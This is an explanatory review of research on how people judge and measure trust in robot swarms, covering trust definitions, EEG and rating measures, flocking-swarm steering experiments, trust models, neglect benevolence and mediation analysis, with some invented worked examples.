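# How people judge the trustworthiness of robot swarms and other leaderless groups of machines

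## Robot swarms, trust and how trust is measured

A robot swarm is a group of robots that coordinate by local rules, without a central controller. Each robot reacts to its own state and to what it senses nearby, including other robots, and the group's behaviour arises from these reactions. Engineers took the idea from animal groups such as bird flocks and ant colonies. They hope to use swarms for search and rescue, environmental monitoring, exploration and military reconnaissance, where a swarm could keep working after losing some robots. People would still supervise these swarms or work near them, and would have to decide when to leave a swarm alone, when to step in and when to doubt what it reports. The study of how people and swarms work together is called human–swarm interaction.

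### How a group without a leader coordinates

Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) distinguish swarms from other multi-robot systems in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, the first survey of the field. The robots in an ordinary team have explicit goals, make plans and can take different roles. A swarm's collective behaviour emerges from the robots' interactions rather than being programmed explicitly, and a single robot usually could not do the job alone.

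In a simple example, five robots, A to E, form a ring, and each senses only the robot on either side of it, so A senses E and B. They start on scattered headings, measured in degrees from north. Each robot then repeatedly averages its own heading with those of its two neighbours and turns to the result. A starts at 0 and both its neighbours start at 30, so A first turns to (0 + 30 + 30) / 3 = 20.

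| Round | A | B | C | D | E | Widest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 30 | 90 | 150 | 30 | 150 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 73 | 80 | 57 | 40 |
| 3 | 49 | 54 | 68 | 70 | 59 | 21 |
| 8 | 59 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 1 |

After eight rounds, all five robots point within a degree of each other, at about 60 degrees, which is the average of their starting headings. No robot started at 60 degrees, had an instruction to turn to that heading, or ever had access to all five headings.

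Without C, the other four still form a chain and still align, though usually on a different heading. If A is also removed, B has no neighbour left, so it keeps its heading while D and E settle on another. The group has then split, even though all three remaining robots are following their rule correctly.

Swarms with more complex rules can behave in more varied ways. Kolling and colleagues describe a model of animal groups, by Couzin and co-workers, in which each individual moves away from others that are very close, aligns with those a little further off and moves towards those further still. Changing the sizes of these three zones, or the starting positions, can turn a loose swarm into a rotating ring or a group travelling in parallel. Someone adjusting such a swarm changes the zones and has to work out or guess what the group will do.

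Some researchers use "swarm" more loosely. Abbass and Mostaghim (2025), in *The road forward with swarm systems*, define a swarm as a self-synchronised, efficient and effective team, and they allow central guidance, as when a sheepdog drives a flock. Several experiments on "swarms" include leader robots, so it helps to check how leaderless each group was.

### Operators, observers and people nearby

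Early research mostly concerned operators, the people who supervise a swarm and can intervene in it. Kolling and colleagues argued that a swarm should have an operator because a person can notice and correct failures of the automation, supply information the robots lack, and convey changes in the mission's goals. They organised their survey around questions about communication, observation, control methods, levels of automation and the timing of commands, but did not include a question about trust.

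Trust in robot swarms has since become a research topic of its own. In *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review of human-factors research, Steane, Oakes and colleagues narrowed 143 articles to 55 and found that trust was one of five recurring themes. They also found very little guidance for designers. In 2025, Lyons, Capiola and colleagues published another review, *Examining the human-centred challenges of human–swarm interaction*, in *Philosophical Transactions A*. According to Abbass and Mostaghim's introduction to the same issue, the review uses human data to examine trust and calls for more efficient interfaces. Abbass and Mostaghim also caution that most studies rely on simulated swarms with simple levels of autonomy, and that nobody knows whether the findings carry over to more complex ones.

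Swarm engineering has advanced faster than research on trust in swarms. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, reports that one person has supervised a mixed swarm of 174 ground and air vehicles, but still lists trust among the gaps that researchers must fill before swarms can work in the real world. *Towards applied swarm robotics* identifies uncertainty about how swarms will behave, and the opacity of their collective decisions, as a key reason regulators and operators are reluctant to deploy them.

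Operators are not the only people whose trust matters. Observers, who watch a swarm without controlling it, have to judge it by what they see. Its legibility, or how quickly and correctly they can infer its goal from its motion, is therefore important. Other people share a space with the robots and may be their customers. In *towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* (2025), for example, novices used an automated cloakroom run by a swarm. Such studies are in the minority because most research, according to *Real-Time Human Interaction with Virtual Swarms in Shared Physical Space*, concerns remote control through a purpose-built interface.

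These roles differ in what a person knows and what they could lose. An operator may have a map and a count of failed robots, and is responsible for the mission. A cloakroom customer sees a few machines at close range and could lose a coat. An observer in a laboratory usually has nothing at stake, so the standard definition of trust, which assumes some risk to the person, fits this role poorly.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

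In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves that trust, whatever people think of it. Reliance is what a person does, such as accepting the machine's advice or leaving it to work. Trust and reliance don't always match. An operator with no time and no alternative may rely on a swarm they distrust, and one who trusts it may take over anyway out of boredom. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when a machine is too complex for its user to understand completely, and a swarm of several hundred robots fits that description.

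Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues use another definition in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*. They follow the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. A willingness is closer to action than an attitude is. Someone who thinks well of a swarm but refuses to rely on it for a mission would trust it if trust is an attitude, but not if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable.

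Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. Hamdan and colleagues explain that an operator who trusts a swarm too little (under-trust) may abort a mission that would have succeeded, while one who trusts it too much (over-trust) may stay with a failing swarm and lose robots or lives. For the behaviour itself, Lee and See use the terms misuse, which is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse, which is rejecting what it can do. They add that reliance is usually a matter of degree, since a person can hand over part of a task.

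It is hard to show that trust is well calibrated, because a trust rating of four out of five does not correspond to any particular rate of success. Most experiments can only check whether trust and performance rise and fall together. They did not in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2023), a study with 120 participants. People who received high-quality data from a simulated swarm trusted it more than people who received poorer data, but the number of casualties they identified correctly did not differ significantly. This looks like over-trust, but better data is a real merit in a swarm, and the comparison cannot show how much trust either group should have had.

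### What a person trusts when trusting a swarm

Lee and See give three grounds on which people trust automation: performance (what the machine does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why it does what it does). Hamdan and colleagues match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds on which people trust each other. All three are fairly easy to identify for an autopilot, because it is one machine with a known design and a maker who built it for a stated use.

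Performance, process and purpose are harder to judge in the ring of five robots. Without A and C, every remaining robot performs perfectly but the group fails, so a verdict on performance depends on whether it concerns the robots or the group. To judge the process, an operator who knows the averaging rule may still need to do the arithmetic to find the final heading, and nobody could do that in their head for hundreds of moving robots whose neighbours keep changing. Nothing inside the robots represents "60 degrees" or "stay together", so any purpose belongs to the people who chose the rule and launched the robots.

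So a person who reports trusting a swarm might have in mind a typical robot, the group, the rules or the designer. Questionnaires rarely separate these. Hamdan and colleagues asked participants to watch and steer a simulated swarm of 256 robots searching for targets, and then to rate three statements, one for each of Lee and See's grounds for trust. The statements were that the swarm had been reliable in the task (performance), that it "adhered to stable principles" (process) and that it "had my best interests in mind" (purpose).

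Agreement with the last statement is hard to interpret. Participants might have been thinking of the experimenters' good intentions, or might have been pleased with the number of targets found, since each one earned them ten cents. A few may have felt that the swarm was on their side. The statement about stable principles is also a problem, because the rules inside each robot can stay fixed while the motion of the group changes completely. The three ratings had a reliability of 0.88, meaning they rose and fell together, and one explanation is that people were giving a single overall verdict three times. Hamdan and colleagues note that people may find it difficult to ascribe intentions to automation, let alone to swarms.

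### Ratings, intentions, behaviour and body signals

Ratings of this kind are the most common measure of trust. They are easy to collect, and they capture opinions that people are aware of and willing to state. People usually give them after a trial, so they miss changes in trust during it. They also depend heavily on the wording of the questions.

Researchers also ask people whether they intend to rely on the swarm. The answers are closer to a decision, but people risk nothing by stating an intention. Some of the items are barely about intention. For example, Hamdan and colleagues used the item "I think using the swarm will lead to positive outcomes", which is a forecast.

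Actual reliance matters most in the end, but it is the hardest measure to interpret. In the same study, some of the robots failed one minute into each three-minute search, and from then on the participant could change the swarm's direction once. Hamdan and colleagues timed how long people waited before doing so, taking a quick intervention as a possible sign of lost trust and a long wait as a possible sign of trust. But participants may intervene early because they have spotted a better route, or wait because they are undecided or not paying attention. The waiting times were almost unrelated to the ratings and the stated intentions, so a study cannot use one of these measures as a substitute for the others.

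Signals from the body could help researchers avoid relying on self-report or ambiguous behaviour, since they can be recorded continuously without interrupting anyone. Podevijn, O'Grady and colleagues (2016) brought psychophysiology, the study of how mental states show up in the body, to human–swarm interaction. Orozco and Artemiadis (2024) make the most ambitious claim about trust itself in *Extracting Human Levels of Trust in Human–Swarm Interaction Using EEG Signals*. EEG, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

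Seven people took part, but a hardware fault left usable recordings from only six. Each watched 15 short simulations in which a swarm had 25 seconds to get about 90% of its members to a target on the screen. A green "explore" swarm spread out and never reached the target. A blue "flock" swarm, which contained 15 randomly chosen leaders drawn to the target, and a red "surround" swarm always reached it. Orozco and Artemiadis labelled every green trial "low trust" and every blue or red trial "high trust". They then split the signal from each of 32 electrodes into ten frequency bands, which gave 320 numbers per trial, and trained a separate classifier for each person to predict the label from these numbers. The classifiers mislabelled one of the 90 trials.

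It is doubtful that the classifier detected trust. Nobody rated their trust during the trials, and the label came from the type of swarm. The types also differed in colour, in pattern of motion and in whether they succeeded, so a classifier could score well by picking up any of these. The study contains evidence that this happened. When Orozco and Artemiadis trained a classifier to tell all three swarms apart, it was right in 83 of the 90 trials, and it mostly separated the blue swarm from the red one, although both were labelled "high trust". The recordings must therefore contain information about the swarms other than trust.

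Two findings support Orozco and Artemiadis. In interviews, all six participants said they had trusted the red and blue swarms to reach the target and distrusted the green one. The differences also appeared mainly at the front and back of the head, where earlier studies of trust in machines had found them. However, the back of the brain processes vision, so a change of colour or motion should also produce differences there. The participants were also observers who lost nothing when a swarm failed, so they lacked the vulnerability that the paper's definition of trust requires.

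It is also unclear how well the method would work for new people. Orozco and Artemiadis found six features that the individual classifiers often shared. A single classifier using only those features was right in 79 of the 90 trials, compared with 60 for always answering "high trust". But they picked the features using the same six people, and they report no test on anyone left out of the training. They call the findings on shared features promising but not definitive, and say that many more participants are needed.

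A clean test would hold the swarm's appearance constant and change only what people believe about its competence. This matters because engineers already want to act on signals of trust. In one University of Southampton project, researchers plan to read operators' brain responses as they search for casualties with a swarm of drones, and to give the swarm more autonomy when trust is high. Even if trust were measured perfectly, this would be risky unless the system also checked the swarm's performance, because a failing swarm would gain autonomy whenever its operator trusted it too much.

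## What operators respond to when they steer a flocking swarm

An operator can see how a swarm is moving but often cannot tell how well the mission is going. Beginning in 2017, a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University studied which of these operators base their trust on. People steered a simulated flock in search of hidden targets and reported their trust while steering. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that operators based their trust mainly on the flock's physical characteristics because they could not clearly perceive its performance.

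Trust was most closely linked to how well the robots' headings lined up and how spread out the robots were. The researchers measured alignment by the variance of the headings, which is low when all the robots point the same way. One measure of spread was the area of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make around the outermost robots.

### The search task

In a 2018 follow-up experiment, *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, Nam, Li and colleagues used the same set-up but varied how much control people had. They recruited 20 people with no experience of swarms. In each five-minute trial, 32 simulated robots moved around a 200-metre square with obstacles and 100 hidden targets. The robots flocked by local rules, but some were leaders that passed a chosen heading on to the others, so the flock was not entirely leaderless.

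Each participant completed three trials at each of three levels of autonomy:

- Manual: the participant set the flock's heading by drawing a line on the screen. The robots avoided obstacles but could not get out of a dead end by themselves.
- Autonomous: a search algorithm chose the headings and the participant only watched.
- Mixed: the algorithm started in charge, and the participant could take over or hand back control at any time. If the flock found fewer than about three targets in 15 seconds, an alert appeared. After ten more seconds of poor results the system recommended a switch, and ten seconds later it made the switch itself. The participant could reverse it.

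Participants reported trust on a slider from −10 (strongly distrust) to +10 (strongly trust). The program prompted them every 30 seconds, and they could move the slider whenever their trust changed. They were told to rate the robots, the search algorithm and the interface as a whole, so the ratings cannot show which of these they trusted.

### Trust and the number of targets found

| | Manual | Mixed | Autonomous |
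|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during trials | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Average number of targets found | 74.3 | 66.4 | 55.6 |
| Average correlation between trust and current performance | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that trust and performance always rose and fell together, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they were unrelated. Within a trial, then, trust was almost unrelated to the flock's performance.

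Across the three levels, however, trust and performance fell together. Nam and colleagues suggest that participants distrusted the autonomous flock because they disliked having no control over it. But that flock also found a quarter fewer targets than the manual one, which is a good reason to trust it less. The mixed trials do support their explanation, because trust was about the same whether the participant (4.1) or the algorithm (3.7) was steering, so being able to take over may have mattered more than doing so.

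Performance was hard to perceive, even though the screen showed the number of targets found, because participants had nothing to compare that number with. The targets were scattered at random, so finding five in 15 seconds might be a poor or an excellent result depending on how many were in the area, and participants could not know how many the flock would have found on another heading.

Trust followed performance a little more closely when people only monitored the swarm. In the mixed trials, the correlation was 0.27 while the algorithm steered, which accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trust, and a statistically insignificant 0.12 while the participant steered. Nam and colleagues think monitoring left people with more attention for the results, and participants did report a much lower workload in the autonomous trials. The researchers also note that earlier research on automation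 found the opposite, with operators losing awareness as machines took over.

Responsibility could also explain the difference. If a participant steers the flock into an empty corner, the lack of targets is the participant's fault and no reason to trust the swarm less, but it is a reason if the algorithm did the steering. So trust should follow performance more closely under the algorithm, even if people pay equal attention in both cases.

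### When operators stepped in

In an average mixed trial, participants switched control 6.5 times and the system switched it five times. Trust averaged 1.9 when participants made the switch and 4.0 when the system did, and Nam and colleagues conclude that people change the level of autonomy when their trust is low. But participants almost never switched without a recommendation, which appeared only after a period of poor results. The recommendation may have both lowered their trust and prompted the switch. The averages also combine switches in both directions, and handing control to the algorithm hardly suggests distrust of it. People who switched more often did not trust the swarm less overall.

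Nam and colleagues also looked at the lines participants drew to steer. They interpreted short lines as corrections by someone unhappy with the flock's behaviour, and long lines as decisions to search elsewhere. Trust was lower during corrections than at other times (4.8 versus 5.1 in manual trials, and 3.4 versus 4.0 in mixed ones). These differences are small on a 21-point range. They were highly statistically significant only because the analysis counted 60 readings a second, or over a million from 20 people. Nam and colleagues defend this by reporting that readings within a group were barely correlated, but a slider that people moved every half-minute or so can't produce 60 independent readings a second.

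In manual trials, people tended to correct the flock when it was less aligned and more tightly packed than usual. In mixed trials, they tended to correct it when it was better aligned and more spread out. Nam and colleagues suggest that people in the mixed trials were working against the search algorithm, which scattered the headings and tended to bunch the robots together.

The reversal is probably just a by-product of who was steering. Drawing a line put the flock into manual mode, so corrections coincided with manual steering, while the moments without corrections included all the time the algorithm was in charge. Heading variance averaged 14.0 under manual steering and 21.2 under the algorithm, which steered 38% of the time. Weighting the two averages by time gives 16.7, almost exactly the 16.8 recorded when nobody was making a correction. The 14.2 recorded during corrections is close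 to the manual average. The areas fit the same pattern, so the reversal is weak evidence about what people look for.

### Predicting trust from what the flock looks like

If trust follows visible features, a computer might be able to estimate trust from those features without interrupting the operator. The group's first model treats trust as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing step-by-step decisions. At each step, the system is in one of a fixed set of states, each with a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken.

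The states in this model combine physical features of the flock. Li (2019), in *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms*, reports that the best later version used two levels of heading variance and five of convex hull area, giving ten combinations such as "well aligned and very compact".

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for rewards that would make a set of actions sensible, whereas usually a programmer supplies the rewards and an algorithm works out the best actions. If an operator keeps correcting a scattered flock but leaves an aligned one alone, the algorithm assigns higher rewards to aligned states. The researchers then predict from these rewards that the operator will trust an aligned flock more. The 2017 version learned the rewards from a single demonstration by the operator.

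In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) built a version of their trust model for each level of autonomy. These versions reduced prediction error relative to an existing model by up to 39.6% in manual trials, 36.5% in mixed trials and 28.8% in autonomous trials. Judging by the figures in Li's thesis, the existing model was a Bayesian network designed for a single robot, which predicts trust from the robot's performance. Li points out that this network normally also uses people's reports of whether their trust has just gone up or down, which the swarm experiment did not collect. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that appearance predicts trust better than performance does.

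### Combining expected trust with feedback

Li's main criticism of the Markov model is that it cannot represent how trust builds up over time. Li instead uses a Kalman filter, which engineers use to estimate something they cannot measure directly, such as an aircraft's exact position, by combining predictions with noisy measurements. Here the filter estimates trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every second, the filter predicts the operator's trust, called the expected trust, from what has just happened to the controls. For example, a correction by the operator lowers it, and a switch of control also changes it. The filter then adjusts the expected trust using feedback from the display about whether the headings have become more or less aligned, whether the flock has spread out or contracted, and whether it has found a target. This feedback comes from several seconds earlier because people take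 time to notice and respond.

The table works through one update with a single cue, the discovery of a target. The two noise settings, Q = 0.001 and R = 1, are Li's, and the other numbers are invented. P is the uncertainty in the filter's estimate of trust, B is the effect of a correction, and C links trust to the cue.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the last estimate of trust | | 0.60 |
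| The operator makes one correction (B = −0.05) | 0.60 − 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Uncertainty grows by Q | P = 0.299 + 0.001 | 0.300 |
| Work out the expected cue (C = 0.1) | 0.1 × 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Compare it with the actual cue, which is 1 because the flock found a target | 1 − 0.055 | 0.945 |
| Work out the gain, K = PC / (C²P + R) | 0.030 / 1.003 | 0.030 |
| Update trust | 0.55 + 0.030 × 0.945 | 0.578 |

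The correction lowered the estimate by 0.05, and finding a target restored a little over half of that. The gain controls how much a cue changes the estimate. It is larger when the filter's prediction is uncertain and smaller when the cues are noisy.

Li fitted a separate filter to each participant at each level of autonomy, using the first two trials, and tested it on the third. The filters' typical error was 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 for the Markov model and 0.23 to 0.26 for the Bayesian network. An error of 0.10 is two points on the original slider, nearly as large as the difference in average trust between the manual and autonomous trials. Li also gave each filter the participant's average trust from the first two trials, but did not check whether predicting that average would have done as well.

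The best-fitting delay was around ten seconds. Li attributes it to the swarm's slow response, the time people need to understand what they see, and the time a change in trust takes to become large enough to report. The reporting schedule could also account for much of the delay, since participants only had to answer every 30 seconds.

Li also concludes that appearance influences trust the most, reasoning that the flock's physical features were the only input shared by all three levels of autonomy. But target discovery was also an input at all three levels. To test the conclusion, Li would need to run the filter without the physical features and see how much worse it did.

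### Losing trust faster than gaining it

Li's filter uses the same weights for good and bad news, but people may lose trust in a swarm more quickly than they gain it. Williams, Chapman and Manzie presented a mathematical framework for such an asymmetry at the 2025 ACM/IEEE conference on human–robot interaction. Williams, Chapman and colleagues reported measurements in a follow-up, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025).

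In that study, 51 people supervised a ring of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. They could widen the ring to search faster or narrow it to detect survivors more reliably, and they reported each rise or fall in their trust. The robots kept to a ring and followed a set path, so participants had little emergent behaviour to judge.

Williams and colleagues compared the recent rate of finding survivors with the average rate so far. They then fitted one equation for each person's trust when the recent rate was below average and another for when it was at or above it. Each equation has this form:

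next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

Performance is the recent rate minus the average. When A is very close to 1, trust changes slowly, and a lower A lets it settle faster towards a new level. Williams and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their values of A:

| Group | Share of people | A in poor spells | A in good spells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.998 | 0.997 |
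| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 0.988 | 0.997 |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.996 | 0.971 |

About a third of people were "quick to lose, slow to gain" trust. In this group, trust fell towards its lower level about four times as fast as it recovered. The optimistic group showed the opposite pattern but was very small. The percentages match groups of 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, rather than 51. The ambivalent group was not fully symmetrical either. Its B was 24.2 in poor spells and 8.9 in good ones, so a shortfall moved trust nearly three times as much as an equal surplus.

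Oddly, B is negative in the pessimistic group's equations. Taken literally, this means trust fell when the swarm's performance improved within a good spell. The asymmetry comes from the other terms. It would be unwise to treat "pessimistic" as a settled type of person. Performance is also the model's only changing input, so the model cannot be used to test whether people were responding to how the ring looked.

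### When leaving a swarm alone helps

An operator who loses trust in a swarm is likely to step in, and that can disrupt a swarm that is working well. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for the idea that a swarm may need time to settle before a new command helps, and that intervening too early can do harm. Under the older concept of neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance declines, attention is always useful.

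Robots that average their headings show why. The five robots in the ring described earlier needed eight rounds to agree on a direction, and a new command after the second round would have set them turning again before they agreed. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots that worked in a similar way. Each robot misread a new heading by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds, so every new command brought the errors back.

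Some trials had a ten-second delay on messages in each direction, so operators waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. They issued fewer commands, 17.8 on average against 27.8 without the delay, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence. But the operators also found fewer targets, 16.7 against 19.9, possibly because they were working from old information. When the display predicted where the robots would be despite the delay, operators still issued only 18.9 commands, but they found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the number found without a delay.

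The clearest case for waiting is a mathematical proof in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) that a delay can help in a class of linear systems. The paper also gives an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene. In an invented example, a flock is heading for a point 100 metres away and covers a tenth of the remaining distance every second. The operator now wants it to stop at 50 metres instead. If the operator redirects it at once, the flock slows down as it approaches and takes 38 seconds to get within a metre of the new goal. If the operator waits seven seconds, the flock is already at 52 metres when it is redirected, and it gets within a metre of the goal 15 seconds after the operator could first have acted.

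People can learn this kind of timing. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) had people redirect a swarm from one formation to another. With practice, the participants came close to the best timing. Displays showing how close the robots were to agreement also helped.

Operators can help a swarm by intervening. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall, in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, tested 36 people with a simulated swarm modelled on honeybees choosing a nest. The swarm chose the best site in 34% of runs by itself and in 60% with human help. But operators could also keep it from deciding at all by constantly sending robots to look at sites. When operators had accurate information about the sites, those who could place eight beacons at a time to attract robots succeeded in only 6 of 12 runs, while those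 limited to one beacon succeeded in 11. When the information was wrong, operators with eight beacons succeeded in 11 runs and those with one succeeded in 7.

Together, the studies suggest a possible vicious circle in which an operator sees a disordered flock, loses trust in it and issues a correction, which causes more disorder and a further loss of trust. No experiment followed that whole sequence. In the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon trials, operators found the most targets when they steered manually, so frequent intervention was not harmful overall there.

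### Whether judging by appearance is a mistake

Operators have good reasons to look at a flock's shape. A spread-out flock can search more ground, while one that has split up may be unable to do its job. In Walker and colleagues' task, for instance, a target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it together. Operators can also see shape immediately, whereas the robots find targets irregularly and partly by luck. An operator who cannot tell whether 20 targets is a good result may be wise to consider whether the flock looks capable of finding more.

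The same cue misleads operators when a swarm works well but looks untidy. The search algorithm in the 2018 experiment scattered the robots' headings, and someone used to a neat flock could take this for a fault. Distrusting the algorithm was reasonable in this case, because it found fewer targets than people did. But operators might have wrongly distrusted a better algorithm if its motion looked just as untidy.

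People may also rely on appearance only when results are hard to judge. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* reports that performance and reliability affected trust more than the style of motion did in the automated cloakroom, where customers could better judge the service.

Operators were right to trust a flock that looked well ordered if its alignment and spread at one moment predicted the next minute's finds better than the recent count of targets did. Otherwise, their trust was an understandable mistake. The 2018 experiment recorded all of these measures throughout every trial, but neither Nam and colleagues' paper on it nor Li's thesis makes the comparison.

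## How a swarm's reliability affects trust and the acceptance of its answers

Trust is easier to study when a swarm gives answers that are either right or wrong than when people steer a flock and have to guess how well it is doing. An experimenter can set the swarm's reliability (the share of its answers that are right) and count how often people accept its answers. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, used a task of this kind to test whether reliability affects how much people rely on the swarm by changing how much they trust it.

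Hussein and colleagues had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones on foraging missions, searching for targets to collect. The swarm used the drones' sensor data to recommend whether to collect each potential target, and the participant could accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers varied the reliability of the recommendations and recorded how participants' trust and behaviour changed.

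In the study, trust played a statistically significant part in the link between reliability and reliance. When the swarm was more reliable, people correctly accepted its answers at a higher rate but correctly rejected them at a lower one. Reliability had no significant effect on how quickly people responded. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size or the levels of reliability, so the numbers in the examples below are invented.

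The recommendations came from the swarm as a whole, so participants could judge it by its answers without interpreting its motion. A single drone making the same recommendations might have produced the same results.

### How mediation analysis works

Reliability could affect reliance in two ways. People might come to trust a swarm that is usually right, and so accept more of its recommendations. Or they might check each target for themselves and accept more recommendations simply because more of them look right. Mediation analysis divides the total effect of reliability into an indirect effect through trust and a direct effect that covers everything else.

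It does this with three numbers:

- *a* is the change in trust when reliability increases.
- *b* is the change in reliance that goes with each extra point of trust, at the same level of reliability.
- *c′* is the change in reliance that remains when trust stays the same. This is the direct effect.

The indirect effect is *a* × *b*, so the total effect is *a* × *b* + *c′*.

Hussein and colleagues used a within-subject analysis, which compares each person's results under different conditions. For example, four people might each judge 100 recommendations from a less reliable swarm and 100 from a more reliable one, then rate their trust in each swarm out of ten.

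| Participant | Change in trust | Change in recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +8 |
| 2 | +1 | +14 |
| 3 | +3 | +26 |
| 4 | +4 | +32 |
| Average | +2 | +20 |

Trust rose by two points on average, so *a* is 2. Each extra point of trust goes with six more acceptances, so *b* is 6. Participant 1 accepted eight more recommendations without any change in trust, so *c′* is 8. The indirect effect is therefore 2 × 6 = 12 acceptances. Adding the direct effect of 8 gives the total of 20, so 60% of the effect in this example goes through trust.

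Real data never fit a line this neatly, so researchers test whether the indirect effect differs from zero by more than chance would easily explain. A significant result does not mean that trust accounts for most of the total effect. A sample of 32 people can easily miss a moderate direct effect, so a nonsignificant direct effect would not mean that trust accounts for all of the total effect.

### Whether trust caused people to accept more

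Hussein and colleagues conclude that trust is "not a mere by-product of the interaction" and can predict reliance. Their result supports the claim about prediction, but it is weaker evidence that raising someone's trust would make them rely on the swarm more.

The experimenters controlled reliability, so they could directly test how it affected trust and reliance. They did not control trust, and Participant 4 in the example might have gained more trust and accepted more recommendations for the same reason, such as paying closer attention and noticing the improvement sooner.

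*Methods in causal inference. Part 2* lists four assumptions behind causal claims of this kind, and randomly assigning the treatment guarantees only two of them. The other two are that nothing unmeasured affects both trust and reliance, and that reliability does not change anything that affects both. The last assumption is doubtful in this task because a more reliable swarm agrees more often with what participants can see for themselves, and that agreement could raise both their trust and their reliance. The analysis would then overstate the effect of trust.

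*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) warns that the assumptions needed to identify an indirect effect may be too strong in many applied settings. It proposes a partial remedy, a sensitivity analysis that shows how far the estimate would change if a hidden factor affected both trust and reliance.

In simulations, *Selecting a Within- or Between-Subject Design for Mediation* found that comparing people with themselves takes about half as many participants as comparing separate groups. But this design assumes that experience in one condition does not carry over to the next, which is doubtful for trust. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass note in *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, an overview of mathematical models of trust, that trust has inertia and may respond to performance only after a delay. Someone who has just worked with an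 unreliable swarm may therefore still be wary of a reliable one.

Chancey's *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response* reports that several studies that accounted for the order of events failed to confirm that a system's characteristics affect people's responses through trust. The order matters because people may accept a recommendation first and decide afterwards that they must have trusted it.

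People's reliance on a machine can also follow its reliability when their trust does not. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People's dependence on the aid followed its reliability, but their trust did not differ between the groups at any point.

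A stronger test would change people's trust while keeping the machine the same. Hussein and colleagues describe an experiment by Clare that came close to this. People scheduled the work of several uncrewed vehicles after Clare gave them either favourable or unfavourable information about the automation. Clare expected people with less trust to intervene more and so improve the results. Overall performance did not differ between the groups, and people with lowered trust made more errors. Clare suggested that intervening so often had overloaded them. Among frequent video gamers, however, those with lowered trust performed better.

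Clare's explanation implies that trust affected how often people intervened. But the same overview cites studies in which people relied on automation less when the risks were high, even though their trust had not changed.

### Why people catch fewer of a reliable swarm's errors

Hussein and colleagues found that the rate of correct acceptances (accepting a right recommendation) rose, while the rate of correct rejections (rejecting a wrong one) fell. This happens when people become more willing to accept recommendations in general. If they had become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, both rates would have risen.

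For example, suppose a participant looks at each target and doubts 20% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones. The table shows the results over 100 decisions for a swarm that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time.

| | 60% reliable, acts on every doubt | 90% reliable, acts on every doubt | 90% reliable, acts on half of doubts | 90% reliable, ignores doubts |
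|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 48 of 60 | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 32 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 12 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Suppose the participant acts on every doubt with the less reliable swarm but on only half of them with the more reliable one. The participant then accepts 80% of the less reliable swarm's correct answers and 90% of the more reliable swarm's, but rejects 80% of the less reliable swarm's wrong answers and only 40% of the more reliable swarm's. The more reliable swarm makes fewer errors, so although the participant is three times as likely to accept each one, the participant's total mistakes per 100 answers fall from 20 to 15.

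In this example, the participant would do even better to ignore all doubts about the more reliable swarm, because acting on them would mean rejecting eight wrong recommendations but also 18 right ones. Acting on doubts about the less reliable swarm is worthwhile because it means rejecting 32 wrong recommendations and only 12 right ones. A fall in correct rejections is therefore not enough to show over-trust, since it could be a sensible response to a better swarm.

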